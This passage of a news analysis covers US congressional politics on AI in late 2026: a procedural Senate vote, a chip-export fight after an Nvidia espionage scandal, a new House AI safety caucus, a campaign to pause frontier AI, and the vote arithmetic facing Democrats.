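The Senate's only reported vote on an AI-related bill after the recess fits that pattern. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The vote was procedural and did not pass the bill, which would not limit AI models.

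The next incident concerned chips. In late October, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang admitted an affair with her and resigned, but returned to his job within two weeks, after Trump lobbied the board. Members of both parties then pushed to add stricter limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. In early December, Huang answered questions at one private and one public congressional hearing. If the limits pass, the spying scandal will probably deserve more credit than any campaign about AI risk, although some campaigners have asked for such limits for years.

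The attack on Hugging Face has had a more lasting effect on how the House organises itself. In November Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. They want it to respond quickly when an AI system fails, find out what happened and tell Congress what to do. The caucus gives offices without technical staff a colleague to ask, which cue-taking depends on, but it can't pass laws or summon witnesses.

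Campaigners have become more ambitious too. In early December a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. That same week, Sanders called for treating AI as a national emergency.

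Democrats can't impose limits by themselves. They have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote. To override a Trump veto, they would need 67 senators and 290 House members if every seat is filled and everyone votes. That is 31 more House members than the 259 they are sure of. The Republicans who signed Beyer's letter or sponsored a bill therefore matter more than their number suggests, and losing Obernolte over state laws would be a serious setback for the FRONTIER Act.

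Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether federal rules should override state ones and whether AI needs its own committee. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel because it would take work away from them. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
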